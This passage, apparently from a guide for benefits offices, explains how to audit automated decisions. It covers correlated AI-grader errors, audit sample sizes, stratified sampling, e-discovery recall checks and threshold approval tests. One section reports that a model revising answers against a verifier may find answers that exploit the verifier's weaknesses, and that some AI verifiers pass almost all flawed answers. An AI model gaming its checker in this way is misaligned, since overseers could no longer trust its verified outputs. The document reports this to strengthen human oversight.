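The choice of added errors matters, because a grader may miss the same kinds of errors as the software it checks. Suppose it catches 80% of errors that staff invented but only 40% of the software's own. If it marks 3% of all cases as wrong, and flags 1% of correct cases by mistake, the first detection rate gives a true error rate of 2.5% and the second gives 5.1%.

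Good evidence shows that models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even those with different designs and makers. When the researchers used one model to mark the others, it overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own.

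### When two graders agree

Asking a second model for its opinion therefore adds less than it seems to. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had AI graders choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with trusted labels. Ten graders, built from five small models with two sets of instructions each, had an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. The researchers convert this into an equivalent number of independent graders:

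10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) ≈ 3.5

They also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies. These were much more accurate, at 91–93% on one dataset, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. By the same formula, the three provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent graders. A majority vote among them was right 93.3% of the time, barely more than their average accuracy of 92%.

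Those figures allow a rough estimate of what agreement is worth. Take two graders who are each wrong on 8% of yes-or-no verdicts. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.64% of cases, and fewer than 1% of the verdicts they agreed on would be wrong. With a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong on about 4.8% of cases, and about 5% of their agreed verdicts are wrong. An office trying to find out whether its released-error rate is 2% can't rely on a standard that is itself wrong 5% of the time. (Choosing between two responses isn't the same as judging a benefit claim, so an office's own graders could do better or worse.)

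Adding weaker models can help a little. On the same dataset, six large models were equivalent to 1.9 independent graders, and their majority vote was right 90.0% of the time. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models, the group was equivalent to 3.8 independent graders and its vote was right 91.5% of the time. A vote of only GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was right more often than that.

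Switching to a different kind of AI judge may not get rid of shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with "decision models", another kind of AI judge, and found that their errors were correlated too. The study suggests several possible causes but can't separate their effects. One is that every AI judge applied the marking rules literally, while the human raters followed unwritten conventions. If so, part of the remedy is a better definition of what counts as an error.

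### A grader with no category for the error

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An AI grader scored each test conversation on whether the agent understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's voice and personalised its replies. Human reviewers found 23 defects in one set of 100 conversations, but the system's automatic quality check had failed none of those conversations.

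The grader detected more problems than this result suggests. It noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 described a problem with the shopping cart or the order confirmation step, and the grader scored 113 of those under brand voice because it had no more suitable category. One test customer mentioned a dairy allergy and then told the agent to confirm the order anyway. The grader had no category for safety, so it scored that under brand voice too.

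None of the 125 notes led to a failed check, because the check didn't use the grader's scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule. The correction for reviewer error doesn't work for such a check, because with no conversations marked wrong, no false alarms and a detection rate of zero, the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

This is one company's product, and the reviewers did find that the grader could catch simpler faults, such as a reply in the wrong language. Zhang and colleagues recommend using automatic grading as a minimum check alongside human review. An office could also use a grader to choose which cases people look at first, as long as people also review a random sample of the cases the grader passed.

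### Social Security's draft checker

AI can also flag possible errors for a person to judge. Staff at the Social Security Administration use a program called Insight to check disability decisions for about 30 known quality issues. If a draft relies on a rule for claimants of a certain age, for example, Insight can compare that rule with the date of birth on file and flag a mismatch. A person then decides whether there is a real error and what to do about it. Glaze and colleagues note that software can locate each finding easily because these decisions follow a fixed sequence of five steps.

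Writers use Insight on drafts, so they can correct an error before the claimant receives the decision. Appeals staff use it on decisions that judges have already issued. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration’s Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies* (2019) describes an internal study of about 50,000 cases at the appeals stage. Analysts using Insight recorded 0.9 errors per case, compared with 0.7 for those who didn't use it. Senior staff returned 12.6% of cases from analysts who used Insight for quality problems, compared with 21.5% of cases from those who didn't.

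Analysts chose whether to use Insight, so those who did may have been the more careful ones. A higher count of errors can also include false flags that an analyst accepted. A second study found that two of the flags were right more than 86% of the time, but that figure leaves out the errors Insight missed. One user told the auditors about legal errors in a decision that Insight hadn't flagged.

The agency expected Insight to reduce the number of decisions that the appeals office sends back to judges. The auditors couldn't tell whether it had, because the agency had tracked too little. Of 274 users who answered their survey, 55 said the flags weren't accurate, and the office in charge of disability policy had not reviewed the flags. Three years later, Glaze and colleagues still described formal evaluations of the program's effect as limited. The agency also plans to use AI to flag problems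 in the reasoning behind disability decisions, according to TMF's *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing*. That page, from a federal technology fund, lists shorter processing times as an expected result.

A fairer test would randomly choose which drafts go through Insight. Reviewers who couldn't see the flags would judge the finished decisions from both groups, and the difference in error rates would estimate the program's effect.

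## Drawing an audit sample large enough to find errors

Experts judge only the cases they receive, but the released-error rate, e, describes every released case. An estimate of e therefore also depends on how many cases the office picks for its audit sample and how it picks them.

### Which cases to draw from

To estimate e, an office has to draw its sample at random from released cases. It can't estimate e from the escalated cases that staff have already worked through, because the release rule selects the cases most likely to be wrong for escalation. In Alves and Vermeersch's test, 43% of the answers held back at one threshold were wrong, compared with 5% of those released.

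The types of error can also differ. If the software applies last year's rent limit to every claim from one district and rates those decisions as high-confidence, caseworkers who review only low-confidence claims may never see the mistake.

Released cases include those that the system closed or rejected without further action, such as a fraud alert it dismissed or a message it filed as a duplicate. These are easy to leave out of the sample because no payment or letter follows and a log of decisions may not list them. Their errors are also the least likely to be found any other way, because nobody complains when the system wrongly dismisses a fraud alert, whereas a claimant may complain about an award that is too low.

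In the US lawsuit *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al* (2021), the two sides disagreed about how to check whether the defendants' search of their files had missed relevant documents. The defendants offered to discuss more search terms if the plaintiffs reasonably believed that some categories were missing. The plaintiffs asked for a random sample of the documents that the search had set aside. They couldn't see those documents, so they would have had little basis for such a belief.

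US laboratories that screen cervical smears face a problem similar to that of an office auditing closed cases. They find most smears negative, and a woman whose smear contained a missed abnormality usually has no symptoms that would make her question the result. Federal rules therefore require laboratories to rescreen 10% of negative smears before reporting the results. The laboratory has to select cases at random and include some from women at higher risk. The people doing the first screening should not know which slides will be rescreened. An office can follow this last practice by selecting its audit cases only after the software has finished processing them.

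Including more high-risk cases helps the laboratory catch errors. CAP Today, a magazine for pathologists, reports that an accreditation checklist now says the 10% should include negative smears from women who had already tested positive for HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancer. But a sample chosen this way will probably have a higher error rate than negative smears in general, so the laboratory can't apply the sample's raw rate to all of them.

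### When the sample contains no errors

If a share e of released cases is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen cases are all correct is (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 1% and n is 100, that chance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. So when a system gets one case in 100 wrong, a 100-case audit will find no errors more than a third of the time.

To rule out a given error rate, the office needs a sample so large that an error-free result would be unlikely at that rate. The usual convention is a chance of 5% or less. Setting (1 − e)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives

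n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − e)

and rounding up gives these sample sizes:

| Error rate to rule out | Error-free cases needed |
|---|---|
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Since ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − e) is close to −e when e is small, n is about 3/e. Equivalently, after n cases with no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n, which is known as the "rule of three". An office that audits 50 cases and finds no errors has shown only that its error rate is probably below 6%.

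These sample sizes work only if every sampled case is correct. One error in 299 raises the upper limit from 1% to about 1.6%. Even a system with a true error rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of getting all 299 cases right. An office that expects a few errors should draw a larger sample from the start.

The number of released cases usually has little effect on how large the sample needs to be. A sample of 299 error-free cases rules out a 1% error rate whether the office released 8,000 cases or 8 million. Somewhat fewer will do if the sample is a large share of all released cases. A rule such as "audit 10%" therefore gives uneven results. An office with 8,000 released cases would audit 800 and, if it found no errors, could rule out a rate of about 0.4%. An office with 500 would audit 50 and, if it found no errors, could rule out only a much higher rate.

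The smear rule has this drawback too, particularly where it applies to individuals. New York State's standard (Wadsworth Center, 2016) requires laboratories to re-examine at least 10% of each cytotechnologist's negative slides. If a cytotechnologist reports 4,000 negative smears a year and misses an abnormality in 20 of them, the laboratory would re-examine 400 slides and expect to find two of the 20. The chance that the 400 include none of them is 12%.

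### When the sample contains some errors

If experts find five errors in 500 cases, the best estimate of e is 1%, and the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 2.3%. For an office with 8,000 released claims, that range means about 25 to about 185 wrong claims.

The two ends of the range are error rates that would make the observed result unlikely. If the true rate were 2.3%, a sample of 500 would contain five or fewer errors only about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 0.3%, the sample would contain five or more errors equally rarely. The interval is called "exact" because it is calculated directly from these probabilities. The simpler formula in many textbooks uses a bell curve, which is a poor approximation when there are few errors.

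The 95% means that if the office drew a new sample every month and calculated an interval each time, at least 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate for their month in the long run. It doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of lying between 0.3% and 2.3% this month. To calculate that chance, the office would also need to say how likely it thought different error rates were before the audit.

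The interval accounts only for chance variation in which cases are drawn. It will be too low if reviewers miss errors or if staff pick the cases whose files are easiest to retrieve, and a larger sample won't fix either problem.

Sample-size calculators can mislead an office about how much precision it needs. In *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, a guide for lawyers who use software to sort documents, Grossman and Cormack (2020) criticise the common belief that a sample of 2,395 guarantees a margin of ±2 percentage points. They point out that such a margin is enormous when the thing being counted is rare. An office with an error rate of 1% learns little from finding that the rate is below 3%. The real margin for rare errors is narrower, because the calculators usually assume that half of all cases are wrong, which gives the widest margin. With 24 errors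 in 2,400 cases, the interval runs from about 0.6% to 1.5%. Halving its width would take about four times as many cases.

### Sampling high-stakes claims separately

Suppose that 400 of the office's 8,000 released claims are high-stakes, perhaps because the claimant faces eviction, and the other 7,600 are routine. A simple random sample of 400 claims would include about 20 high-stakes ones. Even if 6% of high-stakes claims were wrong, there would be a 29% chance of finding no errors among those 20.

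The office can avoid this by splitting the released claims into groups, called strata, and drawing a random sample from each. Here it draws 200 claims from each stratum:

| | Routine | High-stakes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released claims | 7,600 | 400 | 8,000 |
| Claims audited | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Errors found | 1 | 12 | 13 |
| Error rate in the sample | 0.5% | 6% | 3.25% |
| Estimated wrong claims | 38 | 24 | 62 |

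To estimate e, the office multiplies each stratum's error rate by its number of released claims, adds the results and divides by the total number of released claims. That gives 62/8,000, or 0.775%. Pooling the sample without weights gives 13/400, or 3.25%, more than four times the weighted estimate, because high-stakes claims make up half of the sample but only a twentieth of the released claims.

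If the office's error tolerance is 1%, the weighted estimate is within it, but high-stakes claims are wrong six times as often as the tolerance allows. These claims are so few that they add only 0.3 percentage points to the average. Their error rate could rise to 10% and the average would still be just under 1%, so they need their own tolerance, as serious drug safety reports do. The exact interval for their error rate runs from about 3% to 10%, so chance is not a plausible explanation for why it exceeds 1%.

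The evidence on the overall error rate is much weaker because it depends heavily on the single routine error, which represents 38 claims. If the auditors had found no routine errors, the weighted estimate would have been 0.3%, and if they had found two, it would have been 1.25%. Equal samples work well for learning about the high-stakes claims, but an office that mainly wants to know the overall rate should draw more of its sample from the routine ones.

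The office should define the strata before anyone judges a case, using information it had when it released the claims. Automatic refusals and cases closed without action are good candidates for separate strata.

### The check on discarded documents

For years, lawyers have used stratified samples to check automated sorting. In US litigation, each side has to hand over relevant documents the other requests. There can be millions of documents to search, so software often ranks them, lawyers or contract reviewers read the ones near the top, and nobody reads the rest. A common check, called an elusion test, is to draw a random sample of the unread documents and count the relevant ones.

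A court order from January 2018, in U.S. District Court, N.D. Illinois' *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litig* (2018), required a broader check. When a party used software to sort documents, it had to draw three random samples:

- 500 documents that the review had found relevant
- 500 that a human reviewer had marked as not relevant
- 2,000 that the software had excluded from human review

The party then had to mix all 3,000 documents and give them to an expert on the case, without revealing which group each came from or how anyone had classified it earlier. The party used the expert's verdicts to estimate recall, the share of all relevant documents that the review had found, and weighted each sample by the size of its group. Under the order, recall of 70–80% was consistent with an adequate review, but the figure could not settle the matter, because a review might have missed new and important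 documents.

Grossman, who was the court's special master for that case, later published a similar protocol with Cormack. The protocol samples 1,600 documents from the discard pile, which they say is enough to determine whether more than 0.23% of the pile is relevant. By the rule of three, an error-free sample of 1,600 gives an upper limit of 0.19%. Their figure matches the top of a two-sided 95% interval, which is about 3.7/n for an error-free sample. Under either limit, a large pile could still contain many relevant documents, since 0.23% of 4 million is 9,200.

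Checking only the discard pile can make a review look much better than it was. In ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, Douglas Forrest gives a hypothetical example that uses the sample sizes from the 2018 order:

| | Found relevant by reviewers | Found not relevant by reviewers | Discarded by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Sample | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
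| Relevant, according to the expert | 450 | 200 | 40 |
| Estimated relevant documents | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 |

Someone who sampled only the discards would assume that the reviewers had made no mistakes and would estimate recall at 250,000 out of 330,000, or 76%. With all three samples, the estimate is 225,000 out of 605,000, or 37%. A person read and wrongly rejected most of the missed documents.

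Forrest advises plaintiffs' lawyers, who benefit from stricter checks, and he chose the numbers in his example. But he also cites results from real reviews. In a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave, a sample of the discards implied recall of 100%, while an expert's blind review of a random sample from the whole collection put it at 64%. Both results could be right, because the sample of the software's discards contained nothing relevant and the contract reviewers had lost relevant documents at an earlier stage. In a 2024 comparison that Forrest cites, co-authored by Grossman and Cormack, estimates from discards alone were 16 to 36 percentage points too high in five instances.

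Sampling only the discards has practical advantages. According to another ACEDS article, when relevant documents are rare, a useful estimate of recall requires a very large random sample of the whole collection, while the share of relevant documents among the discards is easy to interpret. Courts have not always accepted this approach. In April 2025, a judge in New Jersey considered a plan by Express Scripts, a pharmacy benefit company, to exclude documents that had been through quality control from its validation sample. eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* (2025) reports that the judge was concerned the resulting recall figures would be opaque and possibly unreliable, and ordered the company to sample from the full set of documents, as in the 2018 order.

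A benefits office faces the same choice. Auditing the claims its software released without staff review is like checking the discard pile, because it measures the software's errors on those claims. To estimate how many of all its decisions are wrong, the office also has to sample the claims its staff finished.

### Correcting many AI grades with a few expert verdicts

An office that combines an AI grader with a few hundred expert verdicts can also correct the grader's mistakes without estimating its detection and false-alarm rates. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how to use a small set of trusted answers to correct a large set of machine predictions and calculate a valid confidence interval. The method makes no assumptions about how the predictions came about. *PERRY* (2025), a paper on evaluating decision policies, writes the estimate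 as the sum of two terms. For an audit, with 1 for a wrong claim and 0 for a correct one, these are:

corrected error rate = average AI grade on the other claims + average of (expert verdict − AI grade) on the audited claims

The first term uses the large number of AI grades. The second measures the average error in those grades and removes it.

For example, experts judge 500 of the 8,000 released claims, chosen at random, without seeing the AI grades. The grader marks the same 500 and also the other 7,500. On the audited claims, the results are:

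| Verdict on the 500 audited claims | Claims |
|---|---|
| Experts and grader both say wrong | 11 |
| Only the grader says wrong | 6 |
| Only the experts say wrong | 1 |
| Both say correct | 482 |

Of the 500 audited claims, the grader marked 17 as wrong and the experts marked 12, so the grader overstates the error rate by one percentage point. If it marks 225 of the other 7,500 claims as wrong, or 3%, the corrected error rate is 3% − 1% = 2%. The experts' verdicts alone give 12/500, or 2.4%. The corrected estimate is lower because the grader marked 3.4% of the audited claims as wrong but only 3% of the others, which suggests that the audit sample happened to include a few more bad claims than usual.

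The variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* gives a margin of error of about ±1.1 percentage points, compared with ±1.3 for the experts alone. Without the AI grader, experts would have to judge about 740 claims instead of 500 to reach ±1.1. The 7,500 AI grades therefore save a useful amount of expert work, but they reduce the margin of error far less than 7,500 expert verdicts would.

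A less accurate grader can widen the margin of error. If the grader had wrongly marked 20 of the audited claims instead of 6, the margin would have been about ±1.8 points, and the office would have done better to ignore the grader. As a rough guide, this basic version of the method helps only if the grader and the experts disagree on fewer claims than there are real errors. This is hard to achieve when errors are rare. At an error rate of 2%, the grader has to agree with the experts on more than 98% of claims. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by adjusting how much weight to give the grader's predictions. If they are of little use, the weight falls towards zero and the estimate moves towards the experts' figure.

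The correction depends on several conditions that an office can check or control:

- The audited claims must be a random sample of the same released claims that the grader marks. If experts judged only last year's claims, or only simple ones, the measured difference might not apply to the rest.
- The grader must use the same model and instructions on both sets.
- The expert verdicts must be right, because the method treats them as the truth.
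- The audited sample must be large enough to include some of the grader's mistakes.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* warns that corrected estimates and their intervals can become unstable when there are few expert verdicts. It also warns that a mismatch between the expert-judged cases and the others can introduce a bias that its own diagnostic checks would not detect. The method in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, which uses the grader's detection and false-alarm rates, can tolerate an expert sample whose share of errors differs from that of the other cases, provided those two rates stay the same.

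Perfect agreement can also be misleading. If experts judge 300 claims and agree with the grader on every one, the differences don't vary, so the standard formula gives an interval that is far too narrow. By the rule of three, the grader could still be wrong on up to 1% of claims, so the AI grades provide almost no evidence for an office trying to show that its error rate is below 1%.

Another difficulty arises if experts judge individual fields but the office wants an error rate for whole cases. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes a similar mismatch in search engines, where people judge single documents but the quality score applies to a whole query. The standard method can't handle this mismatch, so the paper reformulates the problem before applying it. Most offices would find it simpler to have the experts judge each case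 as a whole.

### The sample behind food-assistance error rates

Some public programmes must publish an error rate based on expert review. One is the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps people on low incomes in the US buy food. State agencies decide who is eligible and how much each household receives. State reviewers re-examine a random sample of cases, and federal reviewers check some of those again. The official rate adjusts the states' findings for differences between the state and federal reviews, much as expert verdicts correct an AI grader.

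In June, USDA (2026), the federal department in charge of the programme, announced a national payment error rate of 10.62% for the 2025 fiscal year, or $10.1 billion in incorrect payments. The previous year's rate was 10.93%, and USDA (2025) noted that the rate does not measure fraud. Neither announcement gives a margin of error, so it is hard to tell whether the small improvement is real.

The SNAP rate isn't comparable with e because it covers cases that people decided as well as any that software did, and it measures money rather than cases. Overpayments and underpayments both add to it. If 100 households should each receive $200, but ten get $40 too much and five get $40 too little, 15% of the cases are wrong. The payment error rate is $600 out of $20,000, or 3%. Subtracting the underpayments from the overpayments would give only 1%.

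Payment error rates also vary widely between states. South Dakota's rate was 2.47% and Idaho's was 3.85%, according to News From The States. Nebraska DHHS's *Nebraska Reports Low SNAP Payment Error Rate for 2025* gives Nebraska's rate as 5.9% and says only ten states were below 6%.

Under a recent federal law, states at or above that 6% threshold will have to pay 5%, 10% or 15% of the cost of their residents' benefits, in most cases as soon as October 2027. Sample size therefore matters a great deal to a state near the threshold. If a state found errors in 60 of 1,000 randomly chosen cases, its case error rate would be 6%, with an exact 95% confidence interval from about 4.6% to 7.7%. Payment error rates need a different calculation, because a few large mistakes can move them, but they are also uncertain because they come from a sample. Two states with equally accurate payments could fall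 on opposite sides of the threshold because of the cases their reviewers happened to draw.

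## Approving automatic release and renewing the approval

An office deciding whether to let software release cases has the same problem as a state near the 6% line. The error rate in its sample can fall below a limit by chance when the true rate is above it. The office therefore fixes two numbers before anyone judges a case. The error tolerance, α, is the highest released-error rate it will accept, and δ is the highest probability it will accept of approving a rule whose true error rate is α or higher.

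Suppose an office sets α at 5% and δ at 10%. It runs the software on a pilot batch of claims while staff still decide every one, and experts judge a random sample of 200 outputs that the rule would have released. If the true error rate were exactly 5%, the sample would contain 10 errors on average. The office then calculates the p-value, which is the probability of finding as few errors as it did, or fewer, at that rate.

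| Errors in 200 | Observed error rate | p-value if the true rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5% | 0.009 |
| 4 | 2.0% | 0.026 |
| 5 | 2.5% | 0.062 |
| 6 | 3.0% | 0.124 |
| 8 | 4.0% | 0.327 |

With only one rule to test, the office approves it if the p-value is no higher than δ, so the rule passes with up to 5 errors and fails with 6. Six errors is an observed error rate of 3%, but a rule with a true error rate of 5% would make six or fewer errors in about one audit in eight. An office that skipped the test and approved any rule with an observed error rate below 5% would approve a rule with a true error rate of 5% in 45% of audits.

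A failed test doesn't prove that a rule is unsafe. A rule with a true error rate of 4% would pass this test only 19% of the time, and a rule with a rate of 2% would still fail 21% of the time. The office can plan a larger audit from the start, but it can't keep adding cases to an audit already under way until the rule passes, because each extra check makes an unsafe rule more likely to pass by chance. If no rule passes, people continue to decide every case.

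### Testing several thresholds

Most offices will want to compare several release thresholds and use the one that releases the most cases. Suppose experts judge 200 releases at each of three thresholds and find 4 errors at the strictest, 5 at the middle one and 8 at the loosest. The simplest correction for testing several thresholds, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of thresholds. The cut-off is then 0.10/3, or about 0.033, so the strictest threshold passes and the middle one fails, although their observed error rates are close, at 2% and 2.5%.

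The correction is necessary because the office will use the results to choose among the thresholds. If all three thresholds had a true error rate of 5%, each would have a 6.2% chance of showing five errors or fewer. With a separate sample for each, the chance of at least one showing so few errors would be 17.6%, well over the 10% that the office accepted. With 20 thresholds, it would be 72%. The corrected cut-off reduces the chance for three thresholds to about 8%.

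*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) sets out this approach for any model with an adjustable threshold or similar setting. It also describes an alternative that does not divide δ. The office orders the thresholds before seeing the data, usually from strictest to loosest, tests each one against the full δ and stops at the first failure. It can approve an unsafe rule only if the first unsafe rule in the order passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. In the example, the p-values of 0.026 and 0.062 pass at 0.10 and 0.327 fails, so the office can use the middle threshold after all.

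Fixed-order testing can also stop too soon, because a very strict threshold may release few cases. At these settings, a threshold with fewer than 45 judged releases fails even if none of them contains an error.

Both methods cover every rule that passes, so an office with two approved thresholds can use either and switch to the stricter one if something goes wrong later.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks*, used the simple correction with a much tighter tolerance. They wanted no more than 1.5% of released answers to competition maths problems to be wrong, and they set δ at 5%. Their 23 candidate rules relied on checks such as solving the problem several more times and counting how often the answers agreed. The cut-off was therefore 0.05/23, or about 0.002. At that cut-off, even a rule with no errors needs 406 judged releases,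 compared with 199 if it were the only candidate. The chosen rules released 76.1% of answers on average, and in each of 15 tests on answers not used for the approval, fewer than 1.5% of those released were wrong.

The p-value is valid only if errors are independent, which was doubtful here because five versions of one model had answered the same 500 problems. A confusing problem could therefore produce several wrong answers. When Lee and colleagues counted each problem only once, the margins of error grew. An office has the same difficulty if 30 of its 200 audited claims come from tenants of one landlord who uses an unusual form of lease.

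### An approval test on financial questions

*Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) applies this kind of test to a workflow in which one model answers questions and another checks the answers. The questions come from MultiHiertt, a public dataset about company financial reports. A typical question asks how much a division's service sales grew in the year its product sales were highest.

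gpt-5.4-mini wrote an answer with its supporting figures. A stronger model, gpt-6-luna, scored the answer from 0 to 1 and gave short feedback without revealing the correct number. The first model could then revise its answer, for up to ten rounds. Accuracy rose from 53.6% in the first round to 78.3% in the second and 88.7% in the tenth. Releasing every answer after ten rounds would have led to an error rate of more than 11%, above the 5% tolerance.

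Cho and Sun considered 30 candidate rules, each combining a threshold of 0.90, 0.95 or 1.00 with a limit of one to ten attempts. They assigned each pilot question to one of the thresholds at random, ran the workflow until an answer passed and then looked up whether that answer was correct. They could use one judgement to evaluate several rules, because if an answer passed on the third attempt, every rule with that threshold and a limit of three or more would release it.

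Cho and Sun approved rules using a refinement of the simple correction, in which the cut-off for the remaining rules relaxes each time one passes. They reserved a third of δ, which was 10%, for the three rules that allow all ten attempts, since those release the most. They then chose the approved rule with the highest automation rate. They repeated the approval 30 times with different pilot questions and tested the chosen rules on 1,000 held-out questions.

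For comparison, they also tried rules that used no expert judgements and released an answer once the verifier had scored it highly for three or five rounds in a row.

| Rule | Questions released | Wrong among released |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 0.90 or more, three rounds in a row | 86.9% | 8.2% |
| Score of 0.90 or more, five rounds in a row | 81.6% | 6.7% |
| Score of 0.95 or more, three rounds in a row | 82.1% | 7.4% |
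| Score of 0.95 or more, five rounds in a row | 76.9% | 5.7% |
| Score of 1.00, three rounds in a row | 1.3% | 0% |
| Score of 1.00, five rounds in a row | 0.1% | 0% |
| Expert-tested, after 1,000 judgements | 2.5% on average | 1.2% |
| Expert-tested, after 5,000 judgements | 24.17% on average | 1.2% |

Four of the rules based on repeated scores released most of the questions but exceeded the tolerance. The 5.7% error rate is only slightly above 5%, though, and a rule with a true error rate of 5% could easily produce 44 errors in 769 answers by chance.

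The averages for the expert-tested rule partly reflect how often the method approved any rule. With 5,000 judgements, it chose the same rule in 29 of the 30 repetitions. That rule required a perfect score from the verifier within ten attempts, and it released 250 of the 1,000 questions, 3 of them wrong. In the other repetition the method approved no rule, so the average release was slightly below 25%. With 1,000 judgements, it approved this rule only three times. More judgements therefore made the method more likely to approve a good rule, but didn't improve the workflow itself.

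By a rough calculation from the release rates, only about 600 of the 5,000 judgements concerned the 1.00 threshold, because the two looser thresholds released several times as many answers. An office with good reason to expect that only a strict threshold would pass could test only that one and judge far fewer answers. The number of judgements matters because, if judging an answer takes as long as answering the question, a rule that releases a quarter of questions must handle 20,000 of them to save the time spent on 5,000 judgements.

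No experts from a working organisation took part in the study. Cho and Sun started with the benchmark's reference answers, which contained mistakes, and corrected the program that compared answers with them. They then had another AI model, gpt-6.1-sol, check the results against the financial reports, and a researcher settled the ambiguous cases. This review changed 45,275 of the 84,950 labels from wrong to correct and 190 from correct to wrong, raising the share of answers counted as correct from 30% to 83%.

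The error rates in the table therefore depend heavily on an AI-assisted review by a model from the same company as the other two, and models from one company tend to share errors. If the reviewer was too lenient, all the error rates are too low. The study also dropped 377 questions that had no reliable answer, but an office would have to handle such questions. The approval test can use verdicts from any source, but its guarantee is only as reliable as those verdicts.

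### Why stricter thresholds and more attempts can backfire

Allowing more attempts never reduces the number of cases released at a given threshold, but it can raise or lower the error rate. Suppose the software can't process a claim correctly, and the verifier passes 10% of bad answers. The chance of releasing a wrong answer is 10% with one attempt and 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, with ten independent attempts.

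When the first model sees the verifier's feedback, its attempts aren't independent, and false acceptances can become more likely. Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2026) point out in *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* that a model revising its answers in response to a verifier may find answers that exploit the verifier's weaknesses. A verifier that is reliable on single answers can then accumulate false acceptances over repeated attempts.

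Cho and Sun's results on 1,476 of the hardest questions illustrate both effects. At a threshold of 0.90, one attempt released answers to 32% of the questions, and 13.5% of those answers were wrong. A second attempt raised the release rate to 63% and the error rate to 14.4%. At a threshold of 1.00, the first attempt released 32 answers, 2 of them wrong. Continuing to ten attempts released another 238 answers, 2 of them wrong, which lowered the overall error rate from 6.3% to 1.5%.

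Raising the threshold can also change which answer is released. Cho and Sun prove this with three imaginary tasks. In each task, the second attempt is always wrong and the other attempts are always right. The automation rate is 100% at all three thresholds they compare. At the lowest, one task passes on its first attempt, one on its second and one on its third, so one answer is wrong. At the middle threshold, the first task's correct answer no longer scores high enough, so that task also passes on its second attempt and two answers are wrong. At the highest, all three tasks pass on their third attempt and no answers are wrong.

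Some verifiers hardly filter answers. In *Approval Integrity and Recovery in LLM Answer Publication*, a 2026 paper on checking answers before publication, three versions of one type of AI verifier each released between 291 and 301 of the 302 answers that people had marked as containing unsupported claims. A simpler way of using the largest model released only 41, but it also held back a third of the answers that people had found no fault with. An office can't tell which kind of verifier it has without expert verdicts on the answers that pass.

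### How many judgements an approval needs

The number of expert judgements needed depends mainly on the margin, the gap between a rule's true error rate and α. Random variation in an observed error rate shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the required number of judgements grows with the inverse square of the margin. To reliably detect a margin half as wide, the office needs about four times as many cases.

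For example, suppose α is 5% and δ is 10% for a single rule, and the office wants a 90% chance of approving the rule if it is safe. By the usual approximation, a rule with a true error rate of 2% needs about 230 judged releases, while a rule at 4% needs about 2,800. The second rule's margin below 5% is a third as wide, which multiplies the required sample by nine. The rest of the increase comes from the greater random variation at the higher error rate. A rule with an error rate of exactly 5% will pass no more than about 10% of the time, however large the sample.

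Cho and Sun checked this relationship in simulations where they set the error rate. A margin of five percentage points required 600 judgements, and a margin of one point required 16,300, about 27 times as many. The inverse-square rule predicts 25 times as many.

Their experiment with the hardest questions showed the same pattern. The rule that required a perfect score was wrong only 1.5% of the time on the calibration questions. Yet with α at 5% and up to 800 judgements, it passed in none of 30 repetitions, compared with 22 of 30 with α at 10%. An office with too few judgements may therefore have a low automation rate even though its software is good enough for a higher one.

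Running the AI more often can't replace these judgements. Cho and Sun prove this with two hypothetical workflows that give the same answers and scores on every case, although one has an error rate below α and the other above it. Their logs are identical, so only an expert who looks at the answers can tell them apart. No method of choosing cases avoids the inverse-square growth either. Improving the software does reduce the number of judgements needed for approval, because a lower error rate widens the margin.

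### What voids an approval

An approval covers a particular workflow on a particular kind of caseload. Four common changes undo it.

A new model version can be more accurate on average and still break cases that the old version got right. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied updates to small open models. On one set of programming tasks, each update broke 17 to 40 of the 121 to 296 solutions that the old version had got right. If the software releases the broken cases with high confidence, the released-error rate can rise while overall accuracy improves.

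Model updates can also shift the scores that are compared with the release threshold. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models grade student essays and compared five pairs of older and newer versions. Grades shifted in every pair, by as much as 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. If a new verifier scores every case slightly higher, more cases clear the old threshold and the automation rate rises even though the work hasn't improved.

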